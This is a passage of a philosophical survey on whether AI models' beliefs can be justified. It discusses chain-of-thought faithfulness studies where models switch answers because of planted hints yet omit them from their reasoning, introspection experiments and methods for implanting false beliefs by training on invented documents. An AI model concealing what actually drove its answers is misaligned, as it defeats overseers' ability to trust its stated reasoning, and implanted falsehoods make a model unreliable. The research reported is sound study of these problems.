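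Even these tests are inconclusive, because the mixed prompts contain a conflict that the original did not. ChatAI might follow Bob when its sources agree and use the article only when it detects a disagreement. To find out what happened in the original case, the engineer would have to intervene on the network's features while it processed the original prompt.

A model might also find a good argument after settling on its answer for a bad reason. Keith Lehrer described a similar case in 1971. A superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because the cards indicate it. He then finds complicated reasoning that shows the client's innocence. The crime is so horrible, though, that this reasoning could never have convinced him without the cards. Lehrer thought the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Goldman disagreed, because the lawyer's belief comes solely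 from the cards.

Marshall Swain tried to keep both the causal approach and Lehrer's verdict. On his theory, a belief can also rest on a reason that *would* have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. Suppose ChatAI adopts Bob's suggested answer to a mathematical problem and then writes a correct proof. An engineer can test whether the proof meets Swain's condition by removing the suggestion, leaving the proof and seeing whether the model reaches the same answer. Goldman would still call the original belief unjustified, and this seems right. A proof written to support a conclusion the model already had would be a weak safeguard, since the model might have written an equally fluent proof for a false conclusion.

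### Written reasoning and the causes of an answer

Developers train *reasoning models* to write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. If the steps revealed what determined the answer, an evaluator could identify the model's grounds by reading them. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They inserted hints, such as an expert's supposed opinion, into multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

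Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. He used 498 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another stated that the model had picked this answer in an earlier conversation, and a third was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with hints.

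Claude Sonnet 4 then judged that the written reasoning depended on the hint in 69.7 percent of the influenced cases overall. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used explained little of this variation. Models acknowledged the supposed earlier answer in 35.5 percent of the cases it influenced, compared with 79.4 percent for the stolen answer key.

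DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice the figure that Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the gap partly to his more explicit hints and his broader standard for acknowledgement. The judging method also mattered a great deal. For the professor hint, Sonnet's judgments gave 53.9 percent, while a second method, which accepted any mention of certain key phrases and sent the remaining cases to three other models, gave 97.3 percent. The standard Sonnet applied is closer to the philosophical question, because Carla might mention her uncle's letter while explaining her belief about Rome, and the belief could still rest on the sound of the name.

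Some of the switches may have had other causes, because an unsure model can change its answer when anything in the prompt changes. One could estimate how many by comparing how often models switched to the suggested answer and to the other wrong answers.

The final answers Bob sees may be even less informative than the reasoning. About 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, according to keyword counts, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, but the counts don't establish this, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

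Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when the final answer is settled in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by trying to predict it from the reasoning up to a given point. They trained probes on the activations, cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and had another model read the text so far and report whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

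The researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident cut the text by up to 80 percent on MMLU with similar accuracy, but by only 30 percent on GPQA Diamond, the harder test.

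A probe might predict a model's answer before the model has settled on one, just as someone who knows a friend's habits can predict what he will order before he has read the menu. The forced answers are better evidence that the model had already settled on an answer, since the model itself produced them. Together, these results suggest that, on easy questions, most of the written steps did not produce the answer.

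A model's written reasoning seems more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer, a finding *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites from two 2025 studies. Even then, the text may be incomplete. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes "silent error corrections", in which a model makes a mistake in its written reasoning and corrects it internally without changing the text. The written argument then can't be the full basis of the answer, because it doesn't lead to that answer.

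So the critic's second premise is true of many answers, but his conclusion does not follow. Other good grounds may have produced an answer even if the stated ones did not. Claude added 36 and 59 correctly by a method it did not describe, and its wrong description does not make the method bad. Some of the hints were also evidence. A professor's opinion is usually some evidence for an answer, and a stolen answer key is stronger evidence, even though using it would be improper. A model that followed the answer key and then invented a derivation may have been justified in its answer even though it was wrong about why it gave it.

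One of Young's hints provided no evidence, since it only moved the suggested answer to position A. It accounted for just 186 of the influenced cases. A model that picks an answer because it is listed first is like Carla, and its belief is unjustified regardless of what it writes afterwards.

### BonJour's argument for access

A belief can rest on excellent grounds that the believer could never identify. Laurence BonJour thought this was not good enough, and he used Norman the clairvoyant to show why. His argument runs roughly as follows:

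1. A belief is justified only if it is responsible for the believer, given his own view of the situation, to accept it.
2. It is responsible only if he has some reason to think that the belief is likely to be true.
3. The reliability of Norman's clairvoyance is a fact of which he has no inkling, so it gives him no such reason.
4. So his belief about the President is unjustified, even though it comes from a reliable process.

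BonJour supported this with an example. Suppose Norman also has fairly good ordinary evidence that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and he has to bet a large sum either on that or on the President's being in New York. BonJour thought it clearly more reasonable for him to bet on the Attorney General. But if clairvoyance gave him knowledge and the ordinary evidence gave him something less, he ought to bet on the President.

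The bet gives us good reason to think that Norman needs a reason before he *acts* on his belief. A reliabilist can reply that choosing a bet involves a further belief about which of two sources to trust, and that Norman has no reliable way of forming that further belief. His first belief might then be justified even though he would be foolish to bet on it.

It is also unclear how much access the argument requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody could recall every ground for every justified belief. In an emergency, a person forms many beliefs at once from many sights and sounds, and could not list all these cues even after calming down. It is more reasonable to require access to an essential part of the grounds. ChatAI would then need to be able to identify the article, for example, but not every activation through which the article affected its answer.

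Michael Bergmann has argued that requiring access leads to a dilemma. Suppose ChatAI has to be aware of the article and also justifiably believe that the article supports its answer. That belief needs its own justification, so ChatAI has to be aware of what supports it, and so on without end. If ChatAI only has to be aware of the article, without any view about whether it is relevant, the regress stops. But then the truth of its answer may be as accidental from its own point of view as the truth of Norman's belief is from his. Internalists have looked for a kind of awareness between these two options, such as directly seeing that one thing supports another without forming a belief about it. It is hard to say what would count as such awareness in a language model.

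### Parrots, thermometers and speakers

Wilfrid Sellars treated access to reasons as part of a social practice. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he argued that to call a state knowledge is to place it in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. A thermometer reliably indicates the temperature, but it can't give reasons for its reading. On his view, a person's report that a tie is green expresses knowledge only if she also knows that her reports of this kind are good signs of green things.

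Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, often compares a parrot with a human speaker. A trainer can teach a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and the parrot may be as reliable as a person. The person, however, knows that a red thing is coloured, that it is not green, and that odd lighting would be a reason to doubt the report. Brandom's argument goes like this:

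1. To believe that something is red, one has to apply the concept of red.
2. Applying a concept requires some grasp of what follows from it and what counts for or against it.
3. A parrot or thermometer can respond reliably to red things or to heat without any such grasp.
4. So reliable responses are not enough for belief, and therefore not enough for justified belief.

In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, Brandom nevertheless accepts part of the reliabilist view. He discusses people who can sort newly hatched chicks by sex without being able to explain how. A colleague who knows their record can credit them with knowledge, even though the sorters can't defend a particular verdict. But Brandom rejects the idea that *all* belief could be like this. The sorters can form beliefs about chicks because they can give and assess reasons about many other things.

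Unlike the parrot, ChatAI can write pages about parliament, embassies and ministries when asked what follows from Rome's being the capital. The comparison with a parrot therefore can't settle the matter by itself, and a critic has to argue that these replies don't show a grasp of the inferences. Sellars and Brandom also expect a speaker to defend a claim when challenged or withdraw it for a reason. If ChatAI abandons the answer "Rome" as soon as Bob sounds doubtful and returns to it when he apologises, it does neither. An evaluator can test this by comparing its responses to doubt alone with its responses to evidence.

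Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, concludes that such models have reliabilist justification but not reflective justification. On his view, they pass on information whose basis people have already worked out, and only an agent who understands that basis, or who consistently assesses the reliability of its sources, has reflective knowledge. This describes the answer "Rome" rather well, but it fits less well when a model adds two long numbers that nobody has added before, because there is no earlier human result to pass on. If the model still lacks reflective justification in that case, the reason must be that it doesn't understand what it did.

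### Kornblith on reflection

Hilary Kornblith replies in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers expect too much of reflection. He says the internalist view is appealing because unreflective processes sometimes mislead us, so a responsible believer should step back and examine her reasons. But this examination is also a psychological process that produces beliefs, and it can mislead her too. If Alice's belief about Rome needed checking because it came from a fallible process, the result of the check needs checking for the same reason.

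He adds that psychologists have found reflection to be less reliable than it feels. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when they explained their choice, and almost all denied that it had mattered. A reasoning model does much the same when it picks answer A and then writes a derivation. Reflecting in this way may make people more confident without making them more accurate.

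Internalists can reply that if reflection is unreliable, fewer of our beliefs are justified than we thought, but justification could still require access. They can also point out that their condition usually concerns awareness of the grounds for a belief, such as a remembered remark, whereas the shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice. A person can often recall her evidence even if she can't tell how much it influenced her.

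Still, Kornblith's reply makes it difficult to distinguish Alice from ChatAI by their access to reasons. If a model fails the access requirement because it sometimes invents its explanations, the shoppers fail it too. If occasional success is enough, how often a model succeeds becomes an empirical question. And if the purpose of reflection is to catch errors, a check that doesn't involve reflecting on reasons might catch them better.

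### What models can report about their own states

Asking ChatAI about its internal states is a poor test, because it has learned from human writing how people describe theirs. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by recording the activation pattern that represents a concept, adding it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The text never mentioned the concept, so the model could not get a correct answer from the prompt. The strongest models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best. In the most successful set-up, the model detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. Lindsey called the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

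Later work raised doubts about what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the effect in large open models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words. This ability might help a model distrust a faulty state, but it would not give the model access to its grounds for a particular belief, because access requires identifying those grounds.

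Gurnee and colleagues published more detailed evidence in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for internal states that a model is in a position to put into words. For each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they calculated how a small change in the activations would, on average, change the network's final activations:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

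J is a matrix, and the average covers the current and all later positions in the text, over a thousand varied prompts. Combined with the step that turns final activations into word scores, J assigns each word a direction in the layer's activations that tends to make the model use that word now or later. Averaging picks out a general readiness to use the word rather than an effect peculiar to one prompt. The researchers use the term *J-space* for the states they can build from a few of these directions.

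In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the direction for "Soccer" was strongly active. When they swapped it for the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials.

This result alone is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on words. They therefore recorded the model's ordinary representations of concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Exchanging the inside part succeeded in 59 percent of trials, although it typically made up only 6 or 7 percent of the representation's variance. Exchanging the outside part at the same strength succeeded in 5 percent, and this rate fell to zero when the researchers also prevented the concept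 from re-entering the J-space.

They also ran a version of Lindsey's test, and the model named the injected concept in most trials. This result is not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20 percent, because they started the model's reply for it with a claim that it had detected a thought. Their test therefore mainly measures whether the model can name a concept, not whether it would notice one.

The J-space also seems to hold steps in reasoning. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied, "nine" and then "seven" became active in the later layers, though neither word appeared in the text. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even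 when nobody interrupted it, and removing the representations that this training had added largely reversed the improvement. This suggests that some of the states a model can report also help determine what it does.

Other states guide the output without entering the J-space. When a passage called for an adjective next, the model supplied one, but the word "adjective" became active in the J-space only when the researchers had asked about the part of speech.

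The access these experiments show is *availability for report*, which means that the model can put a state's content into words when asked and can use that content in other tasks. For 3² − 2, this comes close to what the weaker form of access internalism requires, because the intermediate result, nine, is an essential part of the grounds for the answer and the model can report it. The stronger form requires the model to recognise *that* nine supports seven, and none of these experiments tests that. They also do not show that a model asked for its reasons would pick out the right state from the many it could report.

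ChatAI may have few grounds to report for its answer to Bob's question. If it recalls "Rome" from training, its original grounds are in documents it can't retrieve. The woman who learned about Lincoln at school is in much the same position, and internalists who count her belief as justified usually say she can appeal to her present memory and its general reliability. ChatAI could write the same thing, but it would only be repeating a familiar sentence unless it had some way to tell what it remembers from what it is guessing. The known-answer features in Claude might make this possible, if the model can report their state accurately.

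### Whether a machine needs epistemic concepts

To recognise something *as* a reason, a system presumably needs a concept of a reason. Pratt argued for a related conclusion in his Princeton dissertation, *Epistemology and Artificial Intelligence* (1987). He asked what it means to say that a computer has reached an unjustified conclusion, or reasoned as it should not have. A reasoner can go wrong by accepting bad principles, or by accepting good ones and drawing a conclusion that they and its beliefs do not permit. The second kind of error makes sense only if what the reasoner's principles permit it to infer is partly independent of what it is disposed to infer.

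Pratt's main claim was that a machine capable of *default reasoning* needs epistemic concepts of its own, because it can't otherwise express the principles it accepts. In default reasoning, a reasoner draws a conclusion unless something counts against it. For example, a program might use a rule that mentions having a reason, such as concluding that a bird can fly unless the program has reason to think the bird is a penguin.

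1. A default reasoner accepts principles about what to conclude in the absence of reasons to the contrary.
2. It can express those principles only by using concepts such as that of a justified conclusion.
3. So it must possess such concepts.

The weak point in Pratt's argument is the step from following a principle to being able to express it. A dog with no concept of a reason may still expect food at six unless its owner has gone out. A network may likewise suppress a default answer when another feature is active, as Claude seems to do with its default refusal to answer. The argument applies more clearly to a program that stores its principles as explicit statements and consults them, as many did in 1987, or to a reasoning model that writes down "I should assume this unless I find evidence against it" and then follows it.

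He also explained what it is to *have* beliefs about justification by describing how those beliefs function, but he did not say what, if anything, they are about. A component analysis could apply this account to a machine's judgements about its own reasoning. That would explain how the machine uses the concept of justification but leave open when its beliefs are justified.

Researchers can test whether language models handle such concepts. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 13,000 questions based on 500 true sentences and 500 false ones. One type of question was "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is always yes, even if p is false. When p was false, the models answered this type correctly 54.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 percent when the false belief belonged to someone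 else, such as James or Mary. The models were also inconsistent about whether knowing something requires it to be true.

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, a later version of the work published in 2025, tested 24 models, divided into older and newer ones. The newer models scored 95 percent on questions about other people's false beliefs and 62.6 percent on questions about the user's. DeepSeek-R1 was right about the user's false beliefs only 14.4 percent of the time. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are not a guide to current systems.

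The results don't show that even those earlier models lacked the concept of belief. A model without it would have had as much trouble with James's and Mary's beliefs as with the user's. More probably, the models had the concept but failed to use it, because they had learned to correct users' mistakes and so answered a question about p when the user had asked about a belief. The test also concerned other people's beliefs, while Pratt's reasoner needs to judge what it is itself entitled to conclude. A model could ascribe beliefs to James perfectly without being able to do that.

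### Consciousness

A model might meet all the conditions discussed so far without having any conscious experience. Declan Smithies holds that its beliefs would then be unjustified. In *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), he relies partly on blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing in some region but can guess with surprising accuracy what is there. His reasoning is roughly this:

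1. A blindsight patient who knows nothing of her success at guessing has no justification from vision for believing that there is, say, an X in the blind region.
2. Her brain does receive visual information about the X, but she has no conscious experience of it.
3. The best explanation of her lack of justification is that visual justification requires conscious experience.
4. Other kinds of justification also depend on consciousness in the end. A stored belief, for example, can justify another belief because of its connection with conscious judgement.
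5. So a being that is never conscious has no justified beliefs.

Jack Lyons, whose account of process types appeared above, takes the opposite view. In *Perception and Basic Beliefs* (2009), he considers *zombies*, imaginary beings that process information and behave exactly as we do but have no experience. A zombie would form the perceptual belief that there is a cat on the mat in the same circumstances as we would, and Lyons thinks its belief would be justified. On his theory, a perceptual belief is justified because a reliable perceptual system of the right kind produced it, and the zombie has such a system. Experience need not serve as evidence for the belief.

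The best reply to Smithies on Lyons's behalf is that the blindsight patient lacks more than experience. Her information is crude, she usually has to be pressed to guess, and she may form no belief at all. Any of these might explain why she lacks justification. Ned Block imagined a *superblindsight* patient who has trained herself to guess without prompting, so that the right answers come to her. Smithies thinks that she still lacks justification unless she knows of her success. But she resembles Norman, and people who think Norman's belief is unjustified offer other explanations, such as that his clairvoyance is isolated from the rest of his mind. To test the role of consciousness, we need a case that differs from normal sight only in lacking consciousness. The zombie is such a case, and Smithies and Lyons disagree about it.

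Anyone who thinks zombies are impossible may also distrust intuitions about them. ChatAI avoids this problem because it, or something like it, exists. But it differs from us in so many ways that it is no cleaner a test of whether justification requires consciousness.

The research on the J-space does not decide between the two views. Gurnee and colleagues modelled their tests on *access* consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. They took no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, compares the results with their own theory of consciousness in the human brain, the global neuronal workspace. Even a close match with that theory would satisfy Smithies only if a system with such a workspace also has experiences,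 which is disputed.

If Lyons is right, an engineer can ask whether ChatAI's belief about Rome is justified without first finding out whether ChatAI is conscious. Smithies's view implies that she can't call the belief justified until she knows whether ChatAI is conscious, even if the circuit is reliable and the model reports its reasons well. On his view, her component analysis could still succeed, but only if the facts about ChatAI's components also settle whether it is conscious.

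## Whether a neural network contains states that could be beliefs

Smithies and Lyons disagree about whether a being without consciousness can have justified beliefs, but both assume that justification belongs to beliefs. So do the other theories described so far. If ChatAI has no belief about the capital of Italy, these theories have nothing to evaluate. An engineer could still measure how often the model's answers are true, but that would not show whether any belief was justified.

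### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's two networks

The best-known argument that a neural network might contain no beliefs predates large language models and was about people. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon asked what it would mean for belief if psychologists' small neural network models of human memory were correct.

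"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" examines what people assume when they explain behaviour by citing beliefs. In one example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is no longer running. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. We can easily understand the suggestion that he drew this conclusion because of the hotel and never thought about the train. But this makes sense only if the two beliefs are separate states, one of which can lead to the conclusion while the other plays no part.

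The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs, as people ordinarily understand them, are states that are separate from one another, have content, and can cause behaviour one at a time.
2. In certain neural networks, no separate state stores any one proposition. The same weights store all of them at once.
3. So if human minds are networks of this kind, people have no beliefs.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon did not claim that human minds *are* networks of this kind, so their conclusion is only conditional.

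To support the second premise, they trained a network to classify 16 propositions about animals, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units to encode the sentence, four hidden units, one output unit and only 68 connections. Training adjusted the weights until the output was high for the true propositions and low for the false ones. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". It learned all 17, but nobody could identify a part that stored the new one. Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and the weights that gave the right answer about fish also gave the right answers about dogs and cats.

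A further difficulty is that both networks store the proposition that dogs have fur, yet they share no pattern of weights that distinguishes them from networks that don't store it. If brains work similarly, psychologists who group people by what they believe might be grouping brains that have nothing relevant in common.

If ChatAI is like these networks, the engineer has no component to cite when she assesses its belief about Rome. She also could not apply the distinction between Alice, whose belief rests on her evidence, and Carla, whose belief does not, because that distinction requires one state to cause a belief while another plays no part in causing it.

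### Activations and dispositions

The argument is about beliefs in the weights, but a network's activations may be a better place to look. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given time, from *dispositional* ones, which a person has even when asleep. In a neural network, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. Two judgements could then be separate patterns of activation even though the same weights produce both.

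Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. Using probes, the researchers could determine from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares held a black piece, a white piece or nothing, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When they changed the activations to represent a different piece on a square, the network predicted moves that fit the altered board. So the network seems to have had states with contents such as "there is a black piece on e4", which the researchers could change individually and which affected its output. This is close to what the first premise requires of a belief.

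Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated an appeal to activations and objected that beliefs last longer than activations. This is a fair point about Alice's belief when she is asleep, but it leaves open whether she makes separate judgements when awake.

A different reply rejects the first premise. On a dispositional theory, believing that Rome is the capital means being disposed to act as if it is, and a disposition needs no part of its own. A bicycle may tend to pull to the left because of how its frame, wheels and load work together. Chalmers notes in passing that someone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, which supports this reply. Alice would then believe that Rome is the capital or it is snowing in Oslo, along with infinitely many similar propositions, and no brain has a separate part for each. A defender of the premise could restrict it to the beliefs from which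 these trivial ones follow, but would then have to show that people store those beliefs separately.

The dispositional reply has trouble explaining why Clouseau, who is disposed to act on both of his beliefs, reasons from only one. Combining the two replies solves this. His brain as a whole gives him both dispositions, but he reasons from his belief about the hotel because only that judgement became active. Similarly, ChatAI's lasting belief about Rome might have no component of its own, while the judgement it forms when it reads Bob's question does. An engineer who wants to know what the answer is based on would have to find that judgement.

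### How to train a probe for truth

Suppose she tries to find it with a probe, using undisputed statements that she has labelled true or false. For each one, she takes the activations for the last token at some layer, a long list of numbers *h*, and fits a list of weights *w* and a number *b* so that

probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The weights *w* define a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it. It never receives the statement itself.

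In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to detect whether statements are true and reported high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that Azaria and Mitchell's statements included ones like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements in earlier work, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, which is about chance, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. The probes may have learned to detect that "Paris" and "France" belong together, which is true whether or not the sentence contains "not".

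Success on a test set doesn't establish that a probe has found a belief. Researchers can only use statements whose truth is settled, and among these, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by most Westerners. Statements that most people get wrong would help to separate these properties, but nobody can label the statements that experts disagree about.

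The network may also not use what the probe detects. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a version of the Othello network whose activations record only the list of moves. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and work out the board from the moves. The probe would be right about every square even though the network had never represented the board.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

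Economists can often find out what a person believes by offering bets. Herrmann and Levinstein note that this won't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it.

A model's answers can also be misleading. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce a system that reports its beliefs honestly, even if the feedback is always correct. The system might instead learn to give whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be true, and during training these answers can be the same as the honest ones. This is a reason to examine a system's internal states. However, the proof assumes that the system has beliefs, in the form of a causal model of its environment, so it gives no reason to think that ChatAI has any.

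Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether an internal state is belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy.** The probe's readings of the state should be mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. The state that Azaria and Mitchell's probes detected fails this standard when the statements include negations.

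They considered asking instead whether the decoded beliefs are reasonable, given the model's training data. They admit that this might be more appealing philosophically, since whoever controls that data can deceive a model as thoroughly as an evil demon could deceive a person. They chose accuracy because it is much easier to test and because true beliefs would better explain why models perform so well.

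How an engineer identifies a network's beliefs affects what she can later conclude about their justification. Suppose she identifies ChatAI's beliefs partly by their accuracy on familiar facts. She can't then treat that accuracy as evidence that the beliefs are reliable, because she used it to decide which states counted as beliefs. She has to measure reliability on questions she didn't use to identify the beliefs.

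Decoded beliefs should be coherent, meaning that they fit together and do not depend on wording. If a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Rome is the capital of Italy" and 0.7 to "Rome is not the capital of Italy", it is not measuring the model's degrees of belief, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used a form of coherence to train a probe without labelling any statements as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this probe, too, broke down when they rephrased sentences using negation. Coherence alone also doesn't show that a probe has found the model's beliefs, because a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe could be fairly coherent.

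**Uniformity** means that the same decoding method should work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found evidence against this in 2023. In some models, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative phrasings.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that this standard is pragmatic, since researchers could hardly use a representation that changed unpredictably from one sentence to the next. That seems right, because Alice's brain may well store facts about cities differently from facts about numbers, and nobody would conclude that she lacks beliefs about either. If ChatAI fails the standard, it may still have beliefs, but they will be hard to find.

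**Use.** The model should use the state, together with other information, to determine its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends the newspaper, the model is using that state. The imaginary Othello probe detects no such state, because changing a board that the network never represented can't change its moves.

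Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses a supposed truth direction by altering it while the model labelled statements as true or false. This is only one task, and a belief should affect others too. If ChatAI believes that Rome is Italy's capital, the same state should affect which hotels it suggests to someone who wants to visit the Italian parliament. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that there is no general test for whether a model uses a state, because nobody yet understands how a language model's states work together to produce its text.

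### Implanting false facts

Another approach is to give a model a new belief and see whether it behaves like the old ones. Kevin Meng and colleagues tried this in 2022 with GPT-J, an early language model. As Chalmers describes, they disrupted the model's processing of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and restored the original activations one layer at a time to find which layers mattered most for the answer "Paris". They then edited one of the important middle layers so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when researchers gave it a sentence beginning "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. The edit had created a link from one phrase to another, which is less than a belief about where the tower is.

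Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran much more demanding tests. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods:

- *Prompting.* Another model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- *Editing.* They used AlphaEdit, a more recent method of changing particular facts in the weights.
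- *Training on invented documents.* They trained the model on 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They first tested whether the model applied the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. For example, they asked it to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run. Prompted models and models trained on the documents usually reasoned and acted as if the claim were true, except when it was blatantly false. Edited models did not do so consistently.

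The researchers then challenged the claims by telling the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave the claim up, but the models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. In a test of six claims with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not noticeably weaken the implanted claims.

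They then used a truth probe trained on general knowledge. For most kinds of claim, it classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false, in both the prompted models and those trained on documents. Yet the prompted models abandoned the same claims when challenged, so a probe can evidently classify a state as true without that state being a belief the model will maintain.

A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics to separate true statements from false ones, tested it on the topic they had left out, and repeated this for each topic. If the probe failed to recognise an implanted falsehood, they concluded that no simple direction in the activations distinguished it from real knowledge. For the claims implanted with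 documents, the results depended on how plausible the claim was:

| Kind of false claim | Example | Probe recognised it as false |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Never |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Always |
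| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Always |

A probe can classify a claim as false even when the model does not disbelieve it. Slocum and colleagues found that a probe of this kind relied partly on features that track how normal a text is, and their invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may have detected a trace of that style rather than disbelief.

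*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the convenience of a prompt with the strength of training. The researchers trained a model on documents about many invented facts, each time stating the relevant fact in a special part of the prompt. Facts stated there then influenced the model more strongly than facts in an ordinary prompt. But the model still gave them up when someone argued against them over several turns, and it did so more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. So as of 2026, the implanted claims that best resemble beliefs are plausible ones that developers have trained into the weights.

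### An unjustified belief or no belief at all

Suppose a model trained to accept 450°F passes all these tests. If it treats 450°F as it treats the other things it has learned, the fact that its developers planted this claim about baking is a reason to question whether the belief is justified rather than whether it exists. People can acquire beliefs from propaganda and forged textbooks, and we usually say that they believe what they learned.

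Grace Helton's argument, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, gives a better reason for denying that it is a belief. She holds that you believe something only if you ought to revise it in response to strong counter-evidence. Since you ought to do only what you can do, a state that can't respond to evidence is not a belief. Slocum and colleagues count resistance to argument as a sign of belief, so if a model almost never gives up a claim under argument, their test could count the claim as a belief while Helton's does not. Comparing the model's responses to good and bad arguments would be more informative, as would putting its true beliefs through the same debate.

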